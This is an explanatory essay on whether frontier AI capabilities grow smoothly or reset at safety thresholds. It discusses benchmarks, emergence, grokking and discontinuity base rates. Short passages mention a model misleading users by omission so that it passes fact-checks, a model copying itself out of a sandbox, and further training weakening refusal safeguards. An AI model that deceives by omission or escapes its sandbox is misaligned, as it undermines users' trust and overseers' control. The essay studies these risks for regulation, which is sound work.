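# Whether Frontier AI Capabilities Settle into a Stable State or Reset at Each Threshold

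## What it means for capabilities to settle or to reset

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers replace their models several times a year. Each time, testers and public authorities have to ask how much of what they learned about the old model holds for the new one. Some observers think every major advance brings new kinds of abilities and makes much of the earlier knowledge useless. Others think capabilities rise along trends regular enough for that knowledge to remain useful, or that capabilities, or at least the features that matter to regulators, will settle into a stable state.

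### Models, generations and tests

Developers train a frontier model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text and code. During post-training, the developer turns this predictor into a usable system, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that post-training techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

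A generation is a developer's new flagship model or model family, compared with the one it replaces. The term does not imply a fixed amount or kind of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational" improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

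An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is cheap and quick enough to let testers compare many models. LAB-Bench, for instance, sets practical tasks from biological research. In a human uplift study, which costs far more, researchers might ask novices to carry out a laboratory procedure, some with a model's help and some without, and compare the groups' success rates. Any result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, since a badly prompted model looks weaker than it is.

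*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers combine such evaluations into a judgement about danger. They may compare a new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. They may test for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe is a barrier to causing serious harm. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end. The comparison with an older model takes the least effort and is usually enough for models behind the frontier. It is much less useful for a model that outperforms all earlier ones, because there is no equally capable model already judged safe to compare it with.

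### Capability thresholds

Since September 2023, developers have been publishing safety frameworks, which are company policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires new safeguards or scrutiny. To set one, a developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe, and works out what the model would have to be able to do to make that path possible. The developer then runs evaluations to see whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer strengthens its security and restricts use, or stops until it can do so. The threat models METR found most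 often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High", a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", there is a real danger that the model opens up "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no precedent, and the safeguards must be in place even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also at that level if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

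OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made Astra the first model designated Critical.

A capability can cross a threshold without changing suddenly, just as a patient's temperature can rise gradually past the 38 degrees that a doctor treats as a fever. Astra's hacking ability may have grown steadily through several versions, and OpenAI needed more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm judgement. OpenAI's definition of Critical does refer to new threats, but a modest gain in skill could be enough to create one.

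Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 risk-management criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A developer could therefore track a model's progress in biology and hacking closely but have no procedure for noticing a danger its thresholds don't cover.

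### Four questions in one phrase

People who ask whether capabilities "converge or reset" may be asking any of these:

- Do capabilities stop rising?
- If they keep rising, do they rise smoothly?
- Do the old tests still measure the new models?
- Does regulatory knowledge still apply, that is, what a public authority knows about models, risks, test methods and companies and can use to make and enforce rules?

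Benchmark scores can level off while the ability they measure keeps growing steadily. Suppose that a model's ability *a* rises by exactly two units with every generation, and that its chance of solving a task of difficulty *d* is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), a standard formula in test theory. A benchmark whose tasks all have the same difficulty might then give six successive generations scores of about 2, 12, 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent. Ability grew by the same amount each time, but the first model scored close to zero and the last two are hard to tell apart by score, a condition known as saturation. Testers can write a harder benchmark, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as the usual response, but that benchmark will also saturate as the models keep improving.

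The opposite can happen too: a measure can go on working while the knowledge attached to it gives out. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of log-perplexity, which gauges how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. For a text of *N* tokens it is

L = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the main values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability that these models gave to the right token was 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Nobody could read the solution of open mathematical problems off that series. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious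 beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, does not know what they will be, and allows that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

The measure has weaknesses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports several that Pachocki himself names, including that developers use different data, that the lowest achievable value is unknown, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits using only a small amount of unseen data.

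Regulatory knowledge can also go out of date when capabilities haven't changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it act in many steps) or a new method of attack can make a safeguard inadequate even if the model is the same. Some knowledge still applies after a large advance. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI followed the procedure it had used in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High threshold in biology. It did more testing, brought in outside experts and tightened security. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had carried its practice of setting thresholds and preparing for them over from biology to hacking, even as it reopened the rules themselves.

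### Smooth in what?

A claim that capabilities rise smoothly is incomplete until it names the horizontal axis. Approximate continuity, the assumption behind most such claims, is that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. It makes no promise about calendar time. If capability C depends on inputs I, and inputs grow over time t, then

dC/dt = (dC/dI) × (dI/dt)

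and progress per year can speed up because inputs grow faster, with no change in what each unit of input buys. Say that every tenfold increase in inputs adds ten points to some index of capability. If developers need two years for a tenfold increase, the index rises five points a year. If they need eight months, it rises fifteen. Plotted against inputs, both histories lie on the same straight line.

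The pace of progress has changed in this way at least once. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a 40 per cent acceleration in October of that year. It measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Plotting capabilities against dates cannot show whether developers were using more resources or using them more efficiently.

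Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which inputs are counted. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would look like a nearly vertical line if plotted against pretraining alone, with a great deal of new ability for almost no added input. The line may slope quite gently if work on post-training and reasoning is counted too. But research effort is hard to measure, so anyone can make almost any jump look smooth afterwards by attributing it to an unmeasured amount of research. The assumption can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand which inputs they will count.

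Regulators work in calendar time, and progress measured that way could look very different from progress measured against computation and research effort. Under one of OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if, among other possible signs, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. Progress might still be continuous relative to computation and research effort, with AI systems supplying much of the effort, but an authority that needed a year to revise a rule would see about thirteen generations go by. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He also says that OpenAI's curve already steepened sharply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly because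 of automation.

### Emergent abilities and discontinuities

An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict it. A discontinuity is a gain far larger than the earlier trend implied for the same increase in inputs. For example, if three successive tenfold increases in training compute added 9, 11 and 10 points to a score and the next added 40, the 40-point gain would be a discontinuity.

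An ability can be emergent without any discontinuity in the underlying trend. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and nobody could have predicted from the scores that this would happen with GPT-4. Log-perplexity had meanwhile gone from 0.99 to 0.91, which looks unremarkable by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said in a comment that TheZvi reproduces that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point. Emergence in this sense depends partly on the forecaster, because an ability would no longer count as emergent if a better method of extrapolation could predict it, even if the model were the same. It may also depend on the scoring rule, a possibility that researchers have tested experimentally.

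### The three views

On the reset view, each capability threshold brings abilities that differ in kind from earlier ones, and authorities must rebuild their tests and much of their regulatory knowledge every time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives a short version of this view, explaining that arguments for the safety of AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

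On the continuity view, capabilities keep rising, but smoothly enough that people can extrapolate from what they know about current models. Although individual tests stop being useful and individual abilities may come as a surprise, an authority that has followed the trends can estimate what the next generation will be able to do and prepare for it.

In the strong form of the stable-state view, capabilities level off. In the weak form, they may keep rising, but the features that matter for regulation, such as the kinds of danger and the methods of testing for them, settle enough that a rule written for one generation of models remains useful for the next.

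## The case that each threshold resets what is known

The reset view is mainly a claim about evidence. Many of its supporters accept that models improve smoothly on average as developers add computation and data, but they doubt that the average tells anyone what the next model will be able to do. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. New models acquire abilities that no existing test looks for.
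2. Testers design evaluations, and the threat models behind them, around abilities they already know about.
3. Good results on existing evaluations are therefore weak evidence about the next model.
4. Regulators' knowledge of AI models rests largely on such results.

So regulators lose much of their knowledge whenever an important new ability appears. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that "each new generation resets the questions we have to ask" and gives hacking as an example. By spring 2026 the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so good at cyber attack and defence that the companies gave them only to selected organisations, which could then repair their own systems sooner. Regulators who had been asking whether a model was safe to release now also had to ask who should get it first.

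### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The first premise draws on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which observed that a model's loss, its overall error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, data and training compute. But the model's performance on a particular task may stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

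Three-digit addition is a clear example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got less than 1 per cent of sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark where guessing scores 25 per cent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60. The gaps between these model sizes are wide, so the figures don't show how steeply performance rose. Since the papers by Wei and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues, researchers have also disagreed about whether such jumps come from the scoring rule. Even so, a developer who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the largest one to be good at addition.

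A model can also have an ability for some time before anyone looks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models prompts from a study in which people had predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers think language models should not be used for such predictions. Nobody had built the models to make them, so a tester working from a list of intended uses would not have thought to check.

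In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for regulating frontier models partly because of what they call the "unexpected capabilities problem," in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and developers can miss them before and after release. A general-purpose model might excel at so many tasks that testing for all of them is nearly impossible. Users can also draw out more of a model's abilities after testing ends. They fine-tune it on their own data or connect it to a search engine, and some found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. The problem also makes safeguards harder to design, because developers can't guard against an ability they haven't found.

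A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if a new model may also have dangerous abilities that testers don't know about. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a known dangerous ability and a separate 10 per cent chance of having one that nobody has thought of. The test for the known ability detects it nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance that it has the known ability falls to about 1 per cent. The chance that it has the unknown one is still 10 per cent, and further testing for the known ability will not lower it.

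### How well old tests predict new models

The calculation assumes that the two abilities are unrelated. If abilities tend to rise together, results on old tests should help predict results on new ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes a relevant experiment.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of new models solving easy questions can be used to predict how those models will do on harder ones. It groups models by the half-year of their release and counts a benchmark question as easy if the three best models of one half-year all got it right. The predictions use only transcripts in which the next half-year's models solved these questions. The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its error was 5.3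 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the old ones.

So testers can learn a lot about a newer model even from very easy tests if they study how it solved them, which counts against the third premise. The method was less reliable when the researchers tried it on earlier periods. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which is the kind of failure the reset view predicts. But the method also failed in mathematics in early 2024 and early 2026, so a new kind of model is probably not the only cause. The questions also all came from science, mathematics, coding and hacking, and the experiment can't show whether old results predict an ability that nobody has written a benchmark for.

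*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more pessimistic about fixed tests. It argues that benchmarks stop being useful faster than testers can replace them, because of saturation, leaked test questions and developers' efforts to raise their results. It proposes a permanent, independent body that keeps renewing its assessments.

The fourth premise is that regulators persistently lack information about AI. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that by the time regulators understand what a model can do and what its effects are, it may be too late to intervene. They draw on the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts and an overall behaviour that is hard to infer from those parts, and they liken the appearance of a new AI ability to a phase transition, such as water freezing. They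 criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the worst effects of a complex system may be unforeseeable.

The premise is only partly true, however. Regulators can learn about developers from incident reports and whistleblowers as well as from test results, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend disclosure rules and monitoring for this purpose. The comparison with freezing water also poses a problem for the argument, because physicists know the temperature at which water freezes and can predict the change. If researchers could find a similar figure for AI, regulators could anticipate an ability even if it were new in kind.

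### The search for a warning sign

Lun Wang called for research of this sort in a May 2026 essay, using the example of a model that misleads by omission. A model that says only true things, but leaves out the one the user most needs, would get full marks from testers who check each statement against the facts. Testers could write a new test for omissions once they noticed the problem, but that would not prepare them for the next new ability. Wang wants researchers to look for "order parameters", quantities that signal an approaching change of regime. The term comes from physics. The magnetisation of iron, for example, is zero above a certain temperature and grows as the iron cools below it. Wang is asking for more than this, since magnetisation shows which state the iron is in but gives no advance notice of a change.

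The essay relies on two results. One concerns grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples learns, much later and quite suddenly, to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

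The researchers then worked out how the finished network did its sums. It turns each number into a rotation about a circle and adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, by combining their rotations. For each possible answer *c* it computes, roughly,

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*. If *c* is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the total is as large as it can be. For wrong answers the terms largely cancel out.

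Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the mechanism had developed at earlier stages of training. They tracked the network's error when it was limited to those five frequencies ("restricted loss") and its error on the training examples with those frequencies removed ("excluded loss"). These measures showed that the network memorised examples for the first 1,400 passes and then built the rotation mechanism over the next 8,000, while its score on new sums stayed flat. The score rose only after that, as training removed what the network had memorised.

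Nanda and colleagues' measures would have given thousands of passes' warning of the jump, but they knew what to measure only because they had taken apart the finished network. The measures apply to small networks and a single task, and the researchers say they have no general way of predicting when the jump will come. Nearly four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers still typically derive a progress measure from a mechanism that has already formed and then apply it to earlier stages of training. They have demonstrated this most completely for grokking.

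The other result comes closer to a forecast. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) studies networks that learn one task after another, which often makes them forget the earlier ones. In one version, each task has its own output layer, the tasks share the layers beneath, and training heavily penalises changes to those shared layers. Two numbers determine what happens. The load, α, is the number of training examples per task divided by the width of the network. The similarity, γ, runs from −1 for directly conflicting tasks to 1 for identical ones.

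Below a load of 1, the network can learn the second task without changing its shared layers, so it forgets nothing. Above 1, if γ is positive, there is a critical load

α_c = 1/γ²

Between 1 and α_c, the network retains the first task perfectly but can't apply the second to new examples at all. Above α_c, it suddenly can, and it partly forgets the first task. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, scrambling some of the pixels to make the second task. A little scrambling gave a similarity of 0.81 and a critical load of 1.51, and more scrambling gave 0.56 and 3.19. The sudden changes occurred where the formula predicted, so at a load of 2 the network would learn the second task with a little scrambling but fail to learn it with more.

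Here researchers can calculate the warning sign from the training data alone. The formula covers only two tasks and a network with one hidden layer, although the same three regimes appeared with longer series of tasks and more usual training methods. Nobody can apply it to a deployed language model, because it requires labelled examples of both tasks in advance. Developers train language models on a mixture of text that comes with no list of tasks, and the reset argument is about abilities that nobody has listed. The result also concerns how one task interferes with another, and does little to explain how a wholly new ability arises.

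### Learning from examples in the prompt

Supporters of the reset view can point to three changes that have already happened and a fourth that may be coming. The first came in 2020 with GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Earlier models with much the same structure could not do this, and Kolt and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3's size.

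Before GPT-3, testers could usually measure how well a system did the job its developer had trained it to do. Older benchmarks, such as those for translation, remained accurate after GPT-3, but each covered only a small part of what the model could do, because any user could give it a new job by typing a few lines. A list of these benchmarks no longer fully described a model, and testers came to rely on broad question sets such as MMLU and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

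### Trained step-by-step reasoning

In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which can use more computation on harder questions. Kolt and colleagues see this as another phase transition. They cite OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years.

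Reasoning models also scored higher than people with doctorates on some science benchmarks, which made those benchmarks much less useful for comparing the best models. A score now meant little unless testers also reported how much computation the model had used to produce its answers. Researchers responded with harder question sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and began to study the reasoning itself. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that hiding the reasoning from judges made prediction errors three to four times larger in coding, hacking and science. Companies with closed models don't consistently let outsiders see that reasoning, so outside testers may lack the evidence that would best replace the old scores.

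It is less clear that this broke the underlying trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models of different generations on one scale, as Epoch AI's index does. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and the paper acknowledges that the trend may have changed. Still, reasoning models can be placed on the same scale as earlier models, which fits a faster rise at least as well as a change in kind. But a method that gives every model a single number would have trouble showing a change in kind even if there had been one.

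### Long autonomous work

Models with tools can now carry out long tasks, such as writing software or attacking a network, with little supervision. Question-and-answer tests barely measure this ability because they don't show whether a model can recover from its own mistake forty steps into a task. Testers replaced them with agentic benchmarks, which give the model a computer and a goal, and with measures such as METR's time horizon.

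The researchers who studied saturated benchmarks could trace their predictions in mathematics and science back to early 2024. But in coding and hacking they had to start in late 2025, because too few earlier models had results on the agentic benchmarks they used.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that even these benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model can do. If testers specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark, developers can also optimise for it, which inflates the score. But getting the best out of an agent is too expensive to do for hundreds of tasks, so testers may also miss some of its capabilities. The paper proposes adding a small number of long, realistic and messy tasks that people follow closely. This should give a better idea of the most an agent can achieve, which matters more for early warning than its average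 score. However, results from a handful of unusual tasks will probably be hard to compare from one generation to the next.

Sexton also identifies a gap in the law. Rules that apply only to models will not cover systems such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which connect models to tools and let them control a computer.

### Models that learn after release

In December 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considered the consequences of the fourth change, which had not yet happened. The coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day, and some chatbots could carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. But no company had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use.

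Such a model could gain a dangerous ability after passing its tests. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives the example of auditors measuring how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a pharmaceutical company then used the model in its research, the model might slowly learn more than the auditors had found. Training compute would become a less reliable guide to what a model could do, and there might be at least as many models as users. Regulators could monitor models continuously or inspect individual users' copies, though either would reduce privacy somewhat. They could also regulate how developers let their models change.

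Further training might also weaken safeguards. In networks with a single output layer for all tasks, Shan and colleagues found that a network forgot its first task most when the second depended on the same features of the data but called for different answers. A user would create similar conditions by training a model to answer chemistry questions fully after its developer had trained it to refuse the dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that the finding applies to large language models, but it suggests that auditors should check for weakened safeguards as well as new abilities.

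### Gradual gains and useful abilities

The main objection is that most of these changes were gradual gains that eventually became large enough to be useful. This could happen with long autonomous work. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish about 5 per cent of such jobs. At 99 per cent per step it will finish 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it will finish 90 per cent. A company would have no use for the first model but might hand its work to the third, although the only difference is that the third makes fewer mistakes.

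Supporters of the reset view can accept this and reply that a regulator has to deal with the useful ability, however gradual the gains behind it were. If criminals can have an AI model carry out a whole cyberattack on its own, a threat model that assumed a skilled person at every step is out of date.

The reply is convincing as long as nobody has been measuring the right thing. If testers had tracked the error rate per step, they could have estimated when a 100-step job would become practical, and regulators could have revised the threat model beforehand. In the grokking experiment, researchers found the right measure only after the jump. The right measure was easier to guess for long autonomous work, since long jobs obviously consist of steps. Much of the disagreement between the reset and continuity views is therefore about how often people can identify the right measure in time.

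The reset argument is strongest for learning after release and learning from examples in the prompt. Learning after release is harder to describe as a gradual gain. If a model changes as people use it, an audit describes it only as it was on the day of the audit, however capable it is. Learning from examples in the prompt had a similar effect, since it changed what testers had to cover as well as how high the scores were.

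These changes are also rare. Developers have released several flagship models a year since 2020, but only three of the listed changes have happened. The changes also don't have to coincide with the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. For example, when Astra reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI already had a definition and a set of tests for that level.

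## The case that capabilities grow continuously

Supporters of the continuity view accept that new models sometimes surprise their testers, but argue that the surprises are small, rare and narrow enough for developers and regulators to handle.

Google DeepMind gave the fullest statement of this position in April 2025, when it published its technical approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The approach assumes approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with inputs. Because this assumption covers only general capabilities, a model could suddenly improve at one task without contradicting it.

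The assumption saves developers a great deal of work. If the next model could be arbitrarily capable, its developer would need safeguards against such a system before training it. If abilities grow gradually, the developer can test its safeguards on today's models and strengthen each one before it becomes essential. Google DeepMind's examples are improving misuse detection as models get better at hacking, and hardening sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) before any model can copy itself out of them.

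The company expects to miss some abilities and counts on users to find them after each release. Relying on users partly addresses the complaint that testers find only what they look for, but it also means the public may learn of a dangerous ability as soon as the developer does.

### Tolerable surprises

Google DeepMind's researchers set three conditions for sudden gains. First, a gain must not be too large, so a model shouldn't go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The dangers they worry about most involve complex plans, which an unreliable model will usually fail to complete. Second, gains must not be too frequent, because a developer can make an occasional emergency effort but can't depend on making one every few months. Third, gains must not be too general. If a model suddenly excels at one skill, its weakness in others will usually limit what it can do in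 practice.

GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt fits the third condition poorly, because it helped with many tasks at once. It fits the second better, because such changes have come only every few years.

The researchers support the assumption with four claims:

1. Large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve.
2. Broad measures of AI capability have risen without sudden jumps, and several teams have predicted average scores from smaller models.
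3. Jumps on individual tasks do happen, but a model almost never goes from guessing to over 90 per cent in one step of scaling.
4. The specific reasons people have given for expecting a jump in future are weak.

The first and last claims rely heavily on earlier work by the research group AI Impacts and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, so their agreement with Google DeepMind does not independently confirm the claims.

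### Many streams of research

A theoretical argument supports the first claim. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough in one of these may contribute little to solving the whole problem.

Sometimes success requires solving all of the smaller problems. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages and a model completes each stage half the time. It will complete the whole attack 12.5 per cent of the time. If researchers make it perfect at the first stage, that figure rises to 25 per cent and stays there until the model improves at another stage.

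In other cases the contributions add up, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. Suppose researchers expect a field to advance 100 points in a year. If everything depends on one line of research, the standard deviation (how far results typically stray from the average) might be 50 points. If the work is divided into 25 independent lines, each with an expected gain of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2, the expected total is still 100, but its standard deviation is √25 × 2 = 10.

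If the totals follow a bell curve, a field with one line of research will gain 150 points or more about one year in six. With 25 lines, the chance in a given year is about one in 3.5 million. Even if one line has a breakthrough and yields 40 points instead of 4, the total rises only from 100 to 136.

This result depends mostly on the lines being independent. If each pair of lines has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the total is √(25 × 2² × (1 + 24 × 0.25)), or about 26. A year of 150 points or more then happens about once in 34 years. Dividing the research into more lines won't bring the standard deviation below 25.

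Google DeepMind claims only that progress on different problems is partly independent. There is some reason to doubt this in frontier AI, because work on coding, mathematics and biology often starts from the same pretrained model, so better pretraining could improve all three together. The argument is more convincing for improvements in tools or specialised training data, which are less likely to affect everything at once.

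### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examines how common jumps are in other technologies. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. For each trend, the researchers extrapolated past progress and calculated how many years early each new result arrived. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

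The group counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. They found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
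|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
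| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain one, so they treat this share as an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8 per cent.

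The trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust discontinuity about once every thousand years, averaged over their whole history. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

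*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, infers from this sort of evidence that a large jump in AI is unlikely unless AI differs from other technologies in some relevant way. AI Impacts considered several possible differences. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody will discover all at once, but people have invented many simple things and large jumps have still been rare. Another is that developers could copy the first AGI onto a huge number of computers, but they can do the same with any software, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts found these arguments for a jump weak but called the question open. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarizes the completed search, reports that large discontinuities were more common than Grace had thought,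 though still not very common.

The base rate is low, but regulators should be careful about applying it to AI. The rate depends heavily on the unit of time. AI Impacts also calculated that 1.4 per cent of new data points in its trends were large, robust discontinuities. If developers set six records a year on some measure of AI, that would imply about an 8 per cent chance of at least one such jump in a year, about 80 times the rate per calendar year. AI Impacts also defines a jump so strictly that it would not count a model three years ahead of the trend, even though such a model would skip several generations of frontier models.

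Grace also found more discontinuities in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, with averages of 4.6 and 0.7 per trend. Features were also more prone to jumps than overall performance, the main thing people were trying to improve. Developers work hard on a model's general usefulness, so the historical evidence supports continuity better there than for a dangerous ability that emerges as a side effect, such as skill at designing pathogens.

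### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The longest-running dispute about continuity concerns "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it would be slow, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

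Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build the worse one first. The second is that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a better one. So a very powerful AI would already have transformed the world by the time anyone built an incredibly powerful one. Christiano thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

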